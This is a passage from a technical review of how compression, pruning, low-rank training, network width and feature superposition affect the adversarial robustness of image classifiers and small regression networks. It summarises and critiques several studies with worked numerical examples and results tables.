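For the unbalanced matrix this gives 1.38, so the true value of 1.9 lies between the two bounds. If a matrix has only k nonzero singular values, then ε = 0 and the lower bound is ‖W‖_F/√k. A matrix of fixed overall size must therefore stretch at least one direction more if it acts along fewer of them.

This argument is conclusive for a single layer, but a full network could still avoid the harm. Later layers might filter out the stretched direction, or the weights might shrink overall. The stretched direction might also carry most of the genuine signal. If the input in the earlier example lay entirely along the first direction, the unbalanced matrix would stretch it to 1.9, and the attacker's 0.19 would again be only 10% of the output. Only experiments can show whether trained networks avoid the harm in these ways.

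To test the bound, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 300 units to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, varying the rank of the layers. The bound correlated closely with the measured rise in loss under attack but was about ten times too large. It is therefore better at ranking these networks than at predicting how much an attack will raise their loss. The alignment between layers showed no consistent trend as compressibility increased, so changes in alignment did not systematically offset the extra stretching.

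### Making networks compressible during training

The most controlled experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. Barsbey and colleagues penalized the sum of the singular values (the nuclear norm), which encourages a few to dominate. They also rescaled the weights at every step to hold the Frobenius norm fixed, so any effect had to come from the singular values' relative sizes, not their overall size. As they strengthened the penalty, the network kept its accuracy under heavier pruning but lost much of its accuracy under attack. The attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden layer's activations more relative to the activations for the clean image, so the response to the clean image did not grow enough to compensate.

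They also traced how attacks find these directions. On one image, PGD settled on a dominant direction by its sixth step. An attack with access only to the network's outputs took about 200 steps, trying random changes and favouring those that did the most damage.

Barsbey and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 2,000 units on CIFAR-10. They used group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows towards zero, to make a few rows dominate, and built the layers from thin matrices to make a few singular values dominate. Both changes reduced robust accuracy, in absolute terms and as a share of clean accuracy. The same happened in ResNet18 and in two more convolutional networks on other image datasets. The ResNet18 result held under several attacks, including one that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation.

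At low compressibility, however, the weakest row penalties slightly improved robustness in two of the convolutional networks. Ordinary group lasso can do this because it also shrinks the weights, but a version designed to ignore their scale had the same effect. Raising the learning rate also improved robustness at first, until it began to make a few rows dominate.

The clearest numbers come from two pretrained vision transformers. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on CIFAR-10 and a Swin Transformer on SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers, using increasingly strong row penalties. They generally limited attacks on networks without adversarial training to a change of 2/255 per pixel.

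| Row penalty | ViT, clean accuracy | ViT, under attack | Swin, clean accuracy | Swin, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are especially convincing because clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points from the top row of the table to the bottom, while accuracy under attack fell by 30. An engineer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed the damage. But the two weakest penalties lowered accuracy under attack by at most three points in either model, so a little compressibility may do almost no harm. The table also lists penalty strengths, not the share of neurons that an engineer could remove, so it doesn't show how much pruning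 is dangerous.

Barsbey and colleagues extended the tests to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs, then had it classify images by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a …". They report that the effect holds across the modern image encoders they tested.

Adversarial training did not remove the difference either. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet18 and a highly compressible one on various mixtures of clean and attacked images. Both became more robust, but the compressible one remained less robust than the other. Training on attacked images from the start gave the same pattern. The weakness also carried over to a new task. When they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 and then replaced only the final classifier to label CIFAR-10, the networks that had been more compressible on the first task were less robust on the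 second.

A universal adversarial example is a single change that fools a network on many images. If compressible networks have a few directions that are sensitive for every input, they should be especially prone to such attacks. Barsbey and colleagues tested this by making networks more sensitive in two ways. Enlarging all the weights made the networks easier to fool with changes tailored to each image, but not with universal ones. Making a few rows of weights dominate, while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed, made both kinds of attack easier. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a general increase in sensitivity would not explain why only the second method made universal attacks easier.

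### What happens when the network is compressed

These experiments mostly changed how networks were trained. Compressing a finished network is different, because dropping a matrix's small singular values leaves the largest one unchanged, and deleting its weakest rows doesn't enlarge the strongest. The theory therefore predicts that a network trained to be compressible will already be vulnerable before compression and will stay so afterward, but not that removing the minor parts of a matrix will make a layer stretch its inputs more.

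Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet18 networks, one ordinary and one compressible. The compressible network never matched the unpruned ordinary network's accuracy, either on clean inputs or under attack. But pruning quickly reduced both kinds of accuracy in the ordinary network, while the compressible one kept considerably more of its accuracy. The compressible network may therefore be the more robust choice when heavy pruning is necessary, even though it starts out less accurate.

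Separately, fine-tuning after pruning made robust accuracy fall much faster than clean accuracy as pruning increased, even when the fine-tuning included attacked images.

The bound also suggests some remedies, such as making the dominant terms more equal. A matrix with singular values of 1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm as the two matrices above, and keeping only its top two directions loses nothing. Yet it stretches changes by a factor of at most 1.41, compared with 1.9 for the unbalanced matrix. Barsbey and colleagues encouraged this balance by penalizing differences in size among the largest 5% of each layer's filters.

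They also changed how much to prune from each layer. Removing the same share from every layer can badly damage one that can't lose much, so they set a common error limit ε and pruned each layer as far as that limit allowed. Together, the two changes let a moderately compressible network keep much more of its clean and robust accuracy during pruning. In another test, discouraging alignment between the dominant directions of neighbouring layers also improved robustness.

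The theory covers removing rows and low-rank approximation. Barsbey and colleagues leave quantization to future work, and rounding weights to fewer bits doesn't necessarily make a few rows or singular values dominate. Evidence for this mechanism therefore doesn't support the claim that a 4-bit model is easier to attack.

### Keeping low-rank networks balanced

Other researchers had found a similar weakness in networks trained at low rank from the start. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) explain it with the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. For the unbalanced matrix above, this is about 5.3. The matrix shrinks an input of length 1 along a weak direction to 0.36, but it stretches a change of 0.1 along the strong direction to 0.19, which is 53% of the output's length.

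When Savostianova and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with 80% of the parameters removed, the condition numbers of the layers grew far more than in the full network. They argue that the few remaining singular values become very large to make up for the missing parameters. Their remedy, CondLR, keeps the singular values within a narrow band during training. They tested it on VGG16, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. For the results in the table, attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and CondLR allowed the largest singular value to exceed the smallest by up to 10%.

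| Training method | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary low-rank training | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| Ordinary low-rank training | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |

With half the parameters removed, the balanced network was more robust than the full one, so low rank doesn't have to reduce robustness. With 80% removed, balancing recovered only part of the lost robustness. Forcing the singular values to be exactly equal worked better at that size, reaching 42.4%, but the network was still less robust than the full one.

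The condition number may miss part of the problem because it ignores the directions that a layer discards. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives it a perfect condition number of 1 when the zeros are ignored. An input of length 1 spread equally over the four directions comes out with a length of 0.71. A change of 0.1 in a direction the matrix keeps is 10% of the input's length but 14% of the output's, although the matrix doesn't stretch anything.

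Balance also doesn't fully explain robustness in full-sized networks. Savostianova and colleagues trained two uncompressed versions of VGG16 with perfectly conditioned layers, which reached 45.1% and 41.2% accuracy under attack, slightly worse than the ordinary network. All these figures come from a single-step gradient attack, so stronger attacks might lower them or change the ranking. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake take the approach further in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*. They also control the condition number during low-rank training, and report less sensitivity to attack without a loss of clean accuracy.

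### Classifiers that use too little of the input

In *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) use "compression" in another sense, to mean that a network bases its decisions on only part of the useful information in the input. They argue that this makes networks fragile because an attacker needs to change only that part.

Suppose, for example, that every input has d coordinates, and the two classes are centred at (1, 1, …, 1) and (−1, −1, …, −1). A classifier that reads only the first coordinate labels both centres correctly, but an attacker can move the first centre to the decision boundary by changing that coordinate from 1 to 0, a distance of 1. The best classifier adds up all the coordinates, so the smallest change that reaches its boundary sets them all to 0, a distance of √d. With 100 coordinates, the best classifier withstands changes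 ten times as large.

Gao and colleagues generalize this using the angle θ between the direction the classifier uses and the direction that really separates the classes. If the size of the classifier's gradient is roughly constant, an attacker needs a perturbation only about cos θ times as large as the one needed against the best classifier. In the example, cos θ is 1/√d. They prove that a gap of this order can arise in several artificial tasks.

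This gap differs from an older one that also involves √d. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that linear classifiers tolerate random noise better than adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √d. Even the best classifier in the example has this older gap, so the older gap can't explain why some classifiers do worse than the best.

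A shortage of parameters doesn't explain this vulnerability either. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, linear networks had 3,000 hidden units for only 12 inputs, with about 42,000 weights in total. Of 50 training runs, 20 produced a network that classified all the training data correctly, and 18 of those relied on the direction that the theory predicted. Gao and colleagues calculated from the weights that these networks could withstand, on average, 36% of the input change that the best classifier could, close to the theoretical 33%.

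The evidence from real images is weaker. Gao and colleagues altered four pictures of spaniels until a large ImageNet classifier labelled them Afghan hounds. The changes were only 6–8% of half the distance to the closest hound picture they had. But the closest picture in a collection may be much further away than the closest possible image that a person would call a hound, so this comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A shorter version by the same researchers, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026), has a more cautious title that fits the evidence better.

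These classifiers compress the information in the input, not their parameters. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), which proposed an earlier form of the hypothesis, points out that a digit classifier reduces 784 pixels to ten scores. It does this regardless of how many weights it has. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) studies compression of the image itself and finds that attacks on compressed images shift a classifier's output more than attacks of the same nominal size on the original pixels.

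Pruning could still connect the two senses if it made a network read less of its input. Suppose the best classifier in the example starts with 100 equal weights and pruning leaves 25. It still labels both centres correctly, but their Euclidean distance to the decision boundary falls from 10 to 5, so an attacker needs to move them only half as far. Pruning makes no difference if the attack is measured by the largest change to any coordinate, because reaching the boundary still takes a change of 1 in every coordinate the classifier reads, whether there are 100 or 25.

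## The case that compression can protect a network

Pruning should make a network harder to fool if it removes weights that contribute little to the right answer but much to an attack's effect. Suppose a linear classifier reads eleven coordinates. One class is centred at a point with 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of the other ten, and the other class is centred at the same point with every sign reversed. If the classifier's weights equal the first centre's coordinates, it gives that centre a score of 1.1, and it changes its answer when the score reaches zero.

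An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 2, so the attack succeeds at ε = 0.55. Pruning the ten small weights lowers the score from 1.1 to 1 but halves the sum to 1, so the attacker now needs ε = 1. Pruning therefore nearly doubles the classifier's resistance to this attack. It slightly weakens resistance to attacks limited by straight-line distance, because the distance from the centre to the boundary falls from 1.05 to 1.

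### Fewer weights and smaller norms

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the two classes are equally common and that the classifier gets a share t of each one right. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages of the correctly classified inputs in the two classes. If errors count as zero, the average straight-line distance to the boundary is

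r₂ = (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂,

and the accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε satisfies

r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For a given Euclidean length, that sum is smallest when a few weights dominate, so sparsity can raise the ceiling on r∞. In contrast, r₂ is largest when w points along μ₊ − μ₋, a direction that usually has few zeros. When Guo and colleagues pruned linear digit classifiers, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks tended to rise, while the average distance stayed about the same or fell slightly.

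For networks with ReLUs, they argue that sparsity helps against both kinds of attack. They suppose that each weight in layer j disappears at random with probability α_j, and bound the Lipschitz constant near a given input, for the difference between two class scores. On average, it is at most

c · (1 − η(α₁, …, α_(d−1))),

where c depends on the unpruned weights and η rises with every α.

The proof supports this case less than the formula suggests. It obtains η from the chance that every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero. The network then gives the same scores for all nearby inputs, so it resists attack only as a classifier that gives every picture the same label would. This chance is tiny in practice. The proof counts a unit as outputting zero only if each of its inputs either comes from another unit that outputs zero or has lost its connection. If a unit has 300 active inputs and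 pruning removes 90% of the weights, the chance that it loses all 300 is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion, and the same must happen to every other unit in the layer. The theorem also assumes random pruning, whereas engineers usually remove the smallest weights. It therefore does little to explain why moderate pruning might help.

A better argument uses the size of the weights directly. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) study networks that control simulated robots while an attacker alters what they observe. For each layer, they take the smaller of the Frobenius norm and the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum, with both sums using absolute weights. Multiplying these values across layers gives an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, and therefore on the reward an attacker can take away. Setting a weight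 to zero can't increase any of these quantities, so pruning can't raise the bound.

But pruning can increase the sensitivity itself. For example, a layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches every input by a factor of 1.41, and its bound is 2. Deleting the −1 lowers the bound to 1.73 but raises the largest stretch to 1.62, because the deleted weight cancelled part of the response in some directions. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its theorem, which shows only that pruning can't reduce the robustness certified by this bound. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that further training can enlarge the remaining weights.

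Their bound on the reward lost under attack, relative to some reference policy, is the sum of three terms: the unpruned network's loss without an attack, the loss from pruning, and the further loss an attack can cause in the pruned network. More pruning tends to raise the second term and can only lower the third, so an intermediate level should work best. On three simulated walking and running tasks, moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the original performance. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for image classifiers with 80% of their weights removed.

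Heavier pruning may have the opposite effect. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (2025) links it to badly conditioned weight matrices, which Savostianova and colleagues also found in low-rank networks. The paper proposes constraining the condition number as well as the number of weights, which would be unnecessary if sparsity alone kept a network's response small and even.

### Robustness on new data

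Adversarial training often works better on the training images than on new ones. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that this gap is severe in dense networks and that suitable sparsity narrows it while keeping accuracy competitive. Sparsity may help because a simpler network has fewer ways to fit the training images by chance.

Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, turn this idea into a bound. Suppose training must choose from a list of |A| possible networks using m examples. A long list is more likely to contain a network that does well on those examples by luck. With high probability, the gap between training error and true error is at most of the order of

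√(log|A| / m).

In their proof, Balda and colleagues shorten the list by replacing the trained network with a simpler copy. They prune each layer by keeping only the units with the largest total incoming weight and the largest weights feeding each of those units, then quantize it by rounding the remaining weights to a fixed grid.

The original weights needn't contain exact zeros. Balda and colleagues call a list of weights effectively s-sparse if

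(Σ√|w_i|)² ≤ s · Σ|w_i|.

Four equal weights have an effective sparsity of 4, while the weights (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an effective sparsity of about 1.6, because the last three hardly matter. A matching definition for whole layers measures how much a few units dominate the rest.

For a network with d layers, the error rate of the simplified copy under attack is at most the share of training examples on which the original network's lead under attack is γ or less, plus a term of the order of

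√(d/m) · (1 + γ/2 − ε)/(γ/2 − 2ε) · Σ_j √(s_j u_j),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here s_j is the effective sparsity of the weights feeding each unit in layer j, and u_j is that of the layer's units. Neither the number of pixels nor the number of classes appears explicitly.

The bound relies on demanding assumptions. No input value may exceed 1 in size, and Balda and colleagues rescale the network so that the largest total incoming weight of any unit in a layer is 1, which means no score can exceed 1 either. The bound also requires γ to be more than four times the attack size ε. In their experiment on handwritten digits, ε is 0.2, so γ must exceed 0.8. The bound then counts a training example as an error unless the correct class keeps a lead of more than 0.8 under attack. If the network's original weights are large, rescaling may shrink the leads far below 0.8.

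In that experiment, Balda and colleagues trained a three-layer network normally for the first half of the run and then introduced adversarial images. Once adversarial training started, the bound began to fall and the weights tended to become effectively sparser. This is consistent with the theory, but because the experiment changed the training method rather than the sparsity, it doesn't show that making a network sparser would make it robust.

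A small gap between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones also doesn't guarantee that a network is robust. Suppose a large network has 80% robust accuracy on its training images and 50% on new ones, while a small network has 40% and 38%. The small network's gap is 2 points instead of 30, but it is still less robust on new images. Balda and colleagues' bound accounts for this by including the training error under attack, which sparsity does not lower. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with too little capacity can't fit the robust task at all, and a guarantee that such a network's performance carries over to new data is of no use.

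### Whether extra width does harm

If extra width makes a network more sensitive, a narrower one could be safer even without pruning. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separate two requirements that robust accuracy combines. The network must classify the clean image correctly, and its answer must be stable, meaning that no allowed change alters it. They trained networks to minimize the average of

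L(x) + λ · max over allowed δ of [ L(x + δ) − L(x) ].

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second penalizes any loss an attack adds. With λ = 1, the sum is the loss on the attacked image, as in Mądry and colleagues' method. A larger λ puts more weight on stability.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for networks of 1, 5 and 10 times a base width, under a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 per pixel. Wu and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that compares the network's output probabilities on clean and attacked images. The first three rows use the same λ, and the last three use the best λ found for each width. The last column is calculated from the robust and clean accuracies.

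| Width | λ | Clean accuracy | Stable answers | Robust accuracy | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 37% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 36% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 36% |
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 35% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 32% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 31% |

At λ = 6, wider networks gave fewer stable answers, and Wu and colleagues conclude that they are more vulnerable to perturbation. But stable answers include wrong answers that the attack didn't change. Subtracting robust accuracy from the share of stable answers shows that the narrowest network gave stable but wrong answers on 21.5% of images, compared with 13.1% for the widest. The extra mistakes account for all of the narrowest network's advantage in stability, and the attack overturned about the same share of correct answers in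 both networks.

The evidence against width is somewhat stronger for Mądry and colleagues' original method. With λ = 1, the attack turned 38% of the narrowest network's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 41% of the widest's. The widest network still had the higher robust accuracy, 50.1% against 48.0%.

Wu and colleagues address this problem by increasing λ for wide networks. Developers often tune λ on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which puts too little emphasis on stability when the large network is trained. Finding the best λ for the widest network by trial took 192 hours of processor time. Wu and colleagues reached the same robustness in 50 hours by recording the ratio between the two parts of the loss in a tuned narrow network, then adjusting λ to keep a similar ratio in the wide one. Once each network had a suitable λ, the widest was the most robust, so these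 experiments don't support choosing a narrow network for safety.

To explain the loss of stability, Wu and colleagues use a theory of very wide networks whose weights barely move from their random starting values. They prove an upper bound on the loss gradient that grows with the square root of the width. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derive a different bound in a similar setting. Their bound rises with width while the network is small, then falls once the network has many more parameters than training examples. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't contradict each other, but together they leave the theory unable to establish that width generally reduces stability. Zhu and colleagues also measure the average response to random changes, which may differ greatly from the response to the worst change.

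In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) give a clearer case in which size does harm. They study a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N weights of the second layer. Each input x is a random list of d numbers, and the network must predict x·β plus noise, where β is an unknown direction of length 1. The attacker can change x by a straight-line distance of up to ε. They derive the exact squared error of the adversarially trained network as N, d and the number of examples n grow in proportion, and simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 closely match it.

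Without an attack, the error peaks when the network has about as many parameters as training examples, and it is lowest for an infinitely large network. With noiseless data and attacks of strength ε up to 0.5, the best network still has more parameters than training examples, but enlarging it further raises the robust error. With ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per input dimension, the robust error in one setting rises over the entire range of network sizes.

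For ε of 1 or more, the trained network does worse at every size than a model that always answers zero. This result is less relevant to ordinary adversarial examples, because a change of length 1 can move the true value of x·β by a full standard deviation, so the attack changes the right answer while the error is still measured from the old one. The results for smaller attacks are better evidence, but the task is unusually favourable to small models, because the target is linear and extra units add random features that the network can't improve by training.

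### Why fitting noisy data smoothly can still take many parameters

These findings seem to conflict with the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Under this law, a network needs roughly nd parameters to fit n noisy examples of dimension d smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) extends the law to classifiers, including quantized ones. Its result covers classifiers that fit the training labels better than the noise should allow. If the data are high-dimensional and suitably regular, the average distance from an input to such a classifier's decision boundary is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers available. For a network with a fixed number of quantized weights, p is proportional to the bits per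 weight, so going from 16 bits to 4 would halve this upper limit.

The law applies to networks that fit the noise in their training data. Hassani and Javanmard measure error on new inputs under attack, and a network can do well on that measure without fitting the noise. They point out that a small model may miss some training points and still have a small Lipschitz constant. For example, a straight line through scattered, noisy points misses most of them, but its output changes gradually with the input. A curve that passes through every point needs more parameters, and unless it has a great many of them, it must also be steep in places.

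The law also gives a minimum size for fitting noisy data smoothly, but a network above that size may still be steep. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that the robust error of very wide networks falls at the best possible rate in a class of regression problems if training stops early enough. If training continues until the network fits the noise, the error under attacks of a fixed size grows without limit as the number of examples increases. In one test, they trained a network with 100,000 hidden units on ten noisy points. Its error under attack fell and then rose as sharp spikes formed at the training points. The width stayed the same, so the harm came from fitting the noise.

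The effect of pruning may therefore depend on whether the network still fits the noise in its labels. If a pruned classifier still fits that noise with far fewer than nd parameters, the law implies that its average distance to the boundary is small. If it stops fitting the noise but still fits the underlying pattern, the law no longer applies, and the classifier may become smoother.

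## The case that the effect depends on task difficulty and capacity

If overlapping features make a network vulnerable, training it to resist attacks should reduce the overlap. Elhage and colleagues predicted this when they first linked superposition to adversarial examples. Later results conflict, with adversarial training making some networks represent fewer features and others more. One possible explanation is that the effect depends on how much capacity a network has relative to the demands of its task. The effect of compression may also depend on this.

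### Adversarial training in toy models

In a brief test, Elhage and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% of the input's length. Gorton and Lewis tested the prediction more thoroughly by training new versions of their toy networks, which reconstruct 100 sparse features from 20 dimensions, on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones, and in one comparison the average overlap between features was about half as large. They were often harder to attack than their crowding would predict, which fits Gorton and Lewis's suspicion that some arrangements of features are safer than others.

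Gorton and Lewis calculate features per dimension by adding up the squared weights and dividing by the number of dimensions. This works because a network usually gives each feature it represents a direction of length about 1. With 60 features in 20 dimensions, the value is 3. But if adversarial training shortened all 60 directions to 0.9, the value would fall to 2.4 even though the network still represented all 60 features. So a lower value doesn't by itself show that a robust network represents fewer features.

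### What a sparse autoencoder measures

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. It turns each list of activations x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the original layer, and the matching entry of z gives its strength in the current input. A common training loss is

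‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|z_i|.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few directions. Another version, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of z. Ideally, each column matches one of the network's features.

Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, whether they were allowed 8, 16 or 32 active entries. Gorton and Lewis infer that these networks have less superposition. A layer with more superposition is harder to reconstruct because it has more features, more of them are active at once, and their overlaps make them easier to confuse.

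They acknowledge that this is only a proxy, but say they can think of no other change that would improve reconstruction. However, a robust network might also be easier to reconstruct because it discards information. Suppose adversarial training takes a layer from 100 features spread over 50 dimensions to 40 features in 20 of those dimensions. The layer still has two features per dimension in use, but it is easier to reconstruct because it contains fewer features.

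Good reconstruction also doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in artificial data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that recovering all the true features generally requires them to be extremely sparse.

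### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use autoencoders to count features instead. They first calculate the share p_i of the total activation that each entry of z accounts for over many inputs. They then combine the shares into an entropy H and a number of effective features F:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, F = e^H.

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker features count for less. The paper's measure of superposition is ψ = F/N, where N is the number of neurons.

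To check the method, Bereska and colleagues applied it to 100 toy networks that squeeze 20 features into 5 neurons. Its results had a 0.94 correlation with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. The count also levelled off as they enlarged the autoencoder, provided λ was large enough. With a small λ, the autoencoder kept splitting features into finer ones and the count kept growing. They therefore recommend comparing counts made with the same settings rather than taking any count literally.

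The measure is less suited to studying attacks because it gives little weight to rare features. Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and give the example of a network with 1,000 features but an F of only 50 because most are rarely active. In a layer of 50 neurons, ψ would be 1, which nominally means no superposition. But 1,000 directions can't all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions, and an attacker can activate the rare features on purpose.

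### Easy tasks add features and hard tasks remove them

Bereska and colleagues used PGD to train fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar but harder collection of clothing pictures. They varied the number of classes from two to ten and the maximum change to each pixel from 0 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training increased the number of effective features to as much as twice the original on two-class tasks but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks, especially in early layers. The effect also depended on width, as single-layer networks with only 8 units or filters lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.

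They summarized these changes by fitting a line to the feature count against the strength of the training attacks, then dividing its slope by the count without adversarial training. A slope of −2 means that training against attacks of size 0.3 removes about 60% of the features. Each step up in the number of classes, from two to three to five to ten, lowered the slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122). At the strongest attack, the predicted feature count, as a percentage of the count without adversarial training, is about 67 points lower with ten classes than with two.

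Among the single-layer networks, the slope rose by 0.220 (standard error 0.037) for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of width. Widening a layer from 8 to 512 units raises the predicted count at the strongest attack by about 27% of its original value, so the number of classes had a larger effect than width over the ranges tested.

They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at four widths, from a quarter of the normal width to double. The slope again rose with width, by 31.0 per logarithmic unit. That number looks large because the slope is measured per full unit of attack strength, which is enough to turn a black pixel white. The actual expansion reached about fourfold, and only in the deepest layers. Early layers lost up to half their features, as the original prediction suggests. The overall slope gives more weight to layers with more parameters, which in a ResNet are mostly the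 deep ones, so it largely hides the early losses.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has two regimes. In the abundance regime, an easy task leaves a network with spare capacity, which it can use to add defensive features. In the scarcity regime, a hard task already fills the network, so it can become robust only by giving up some features.

Dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, produced a similar pattern without any attacks. It reduced the number of effective features by up to half, with the sharpest drop in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network has to copy each feature across several neurons to keep working despite the random losses, which leaves room for fewer features. Resistance to attack may use up capacity in the same way.

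Some results don't fit the two regimes neatly. With three classes, weak adversarial training often added features and strong training removed them. Some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. The effects were also statistically weaker in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones. The fitted slopes combine measurements on clean and attacked inputs. Attacks can activate unusual combinations of features, so part of a rise in the feature count could come from the inputs rather than from what the network learned.

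### Which features a robust network drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used Gorton and Lewis's toy set-up to examine what adversarial training removes, and counted a feature as dropped if its direction was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels tested, so adversarial training did more than shorten the directions.

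However, Elimadi chose these levels, at which each feature is absent from 78–90% of inputs, because the difference appeared consistently there. Both kinds of network dropped most features when each was absent from 70% of inputs or fewer, and kept them all at 98% or more. So even in a toy model, the effect of adversarial training on how many features a network keeps depends on how hard the features are to fit in.

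In a second experiment, Elimadi multiplied the values of 30 features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2, labelling the small ones "non-robust" in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at every sparsity level, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The adversarially trained network still had to fit 30 features into 20 dimensions, so it remained crowded, though much less than before.

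This result may follow from the design. Elimadi chose both amplitudes and limited attacks to a tenth of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the large features. When each feature is present on a tenth of inputs, a typical input contains three large features with values near 5.7 and seven small ones near 0.19. The attack limit is then about 0.9, while the seven small features have a combined length of about 0.5, so an attacker can erase all seven and still make further changes. Defending the small features would also do little to reduce the network's error, because ignoring one adds at most 0.04 to the squared error, compared with 36 for a large one.

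The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training can discard features too faint to survive the attack. In work on classifiers, a non-robust feature is one that helps predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. Such a feature need not be faint. Elimadi calls the artificial version an approximation and notes that the result can be sensitive to the amplitude ratio.

### Whether the findings conflict

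The three studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks have five times as many features as dimensions. Their image classifiers also face a demanding task, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, ResNet-18 classifies images using only 512 dimensions. Both cases are plausibly in the scarcity regime, where Bereska and colleagues also find fewer features after adversarial training. Elimadi's structured experiment similarly forces the network to choose among features, by making most of them too small to protect.

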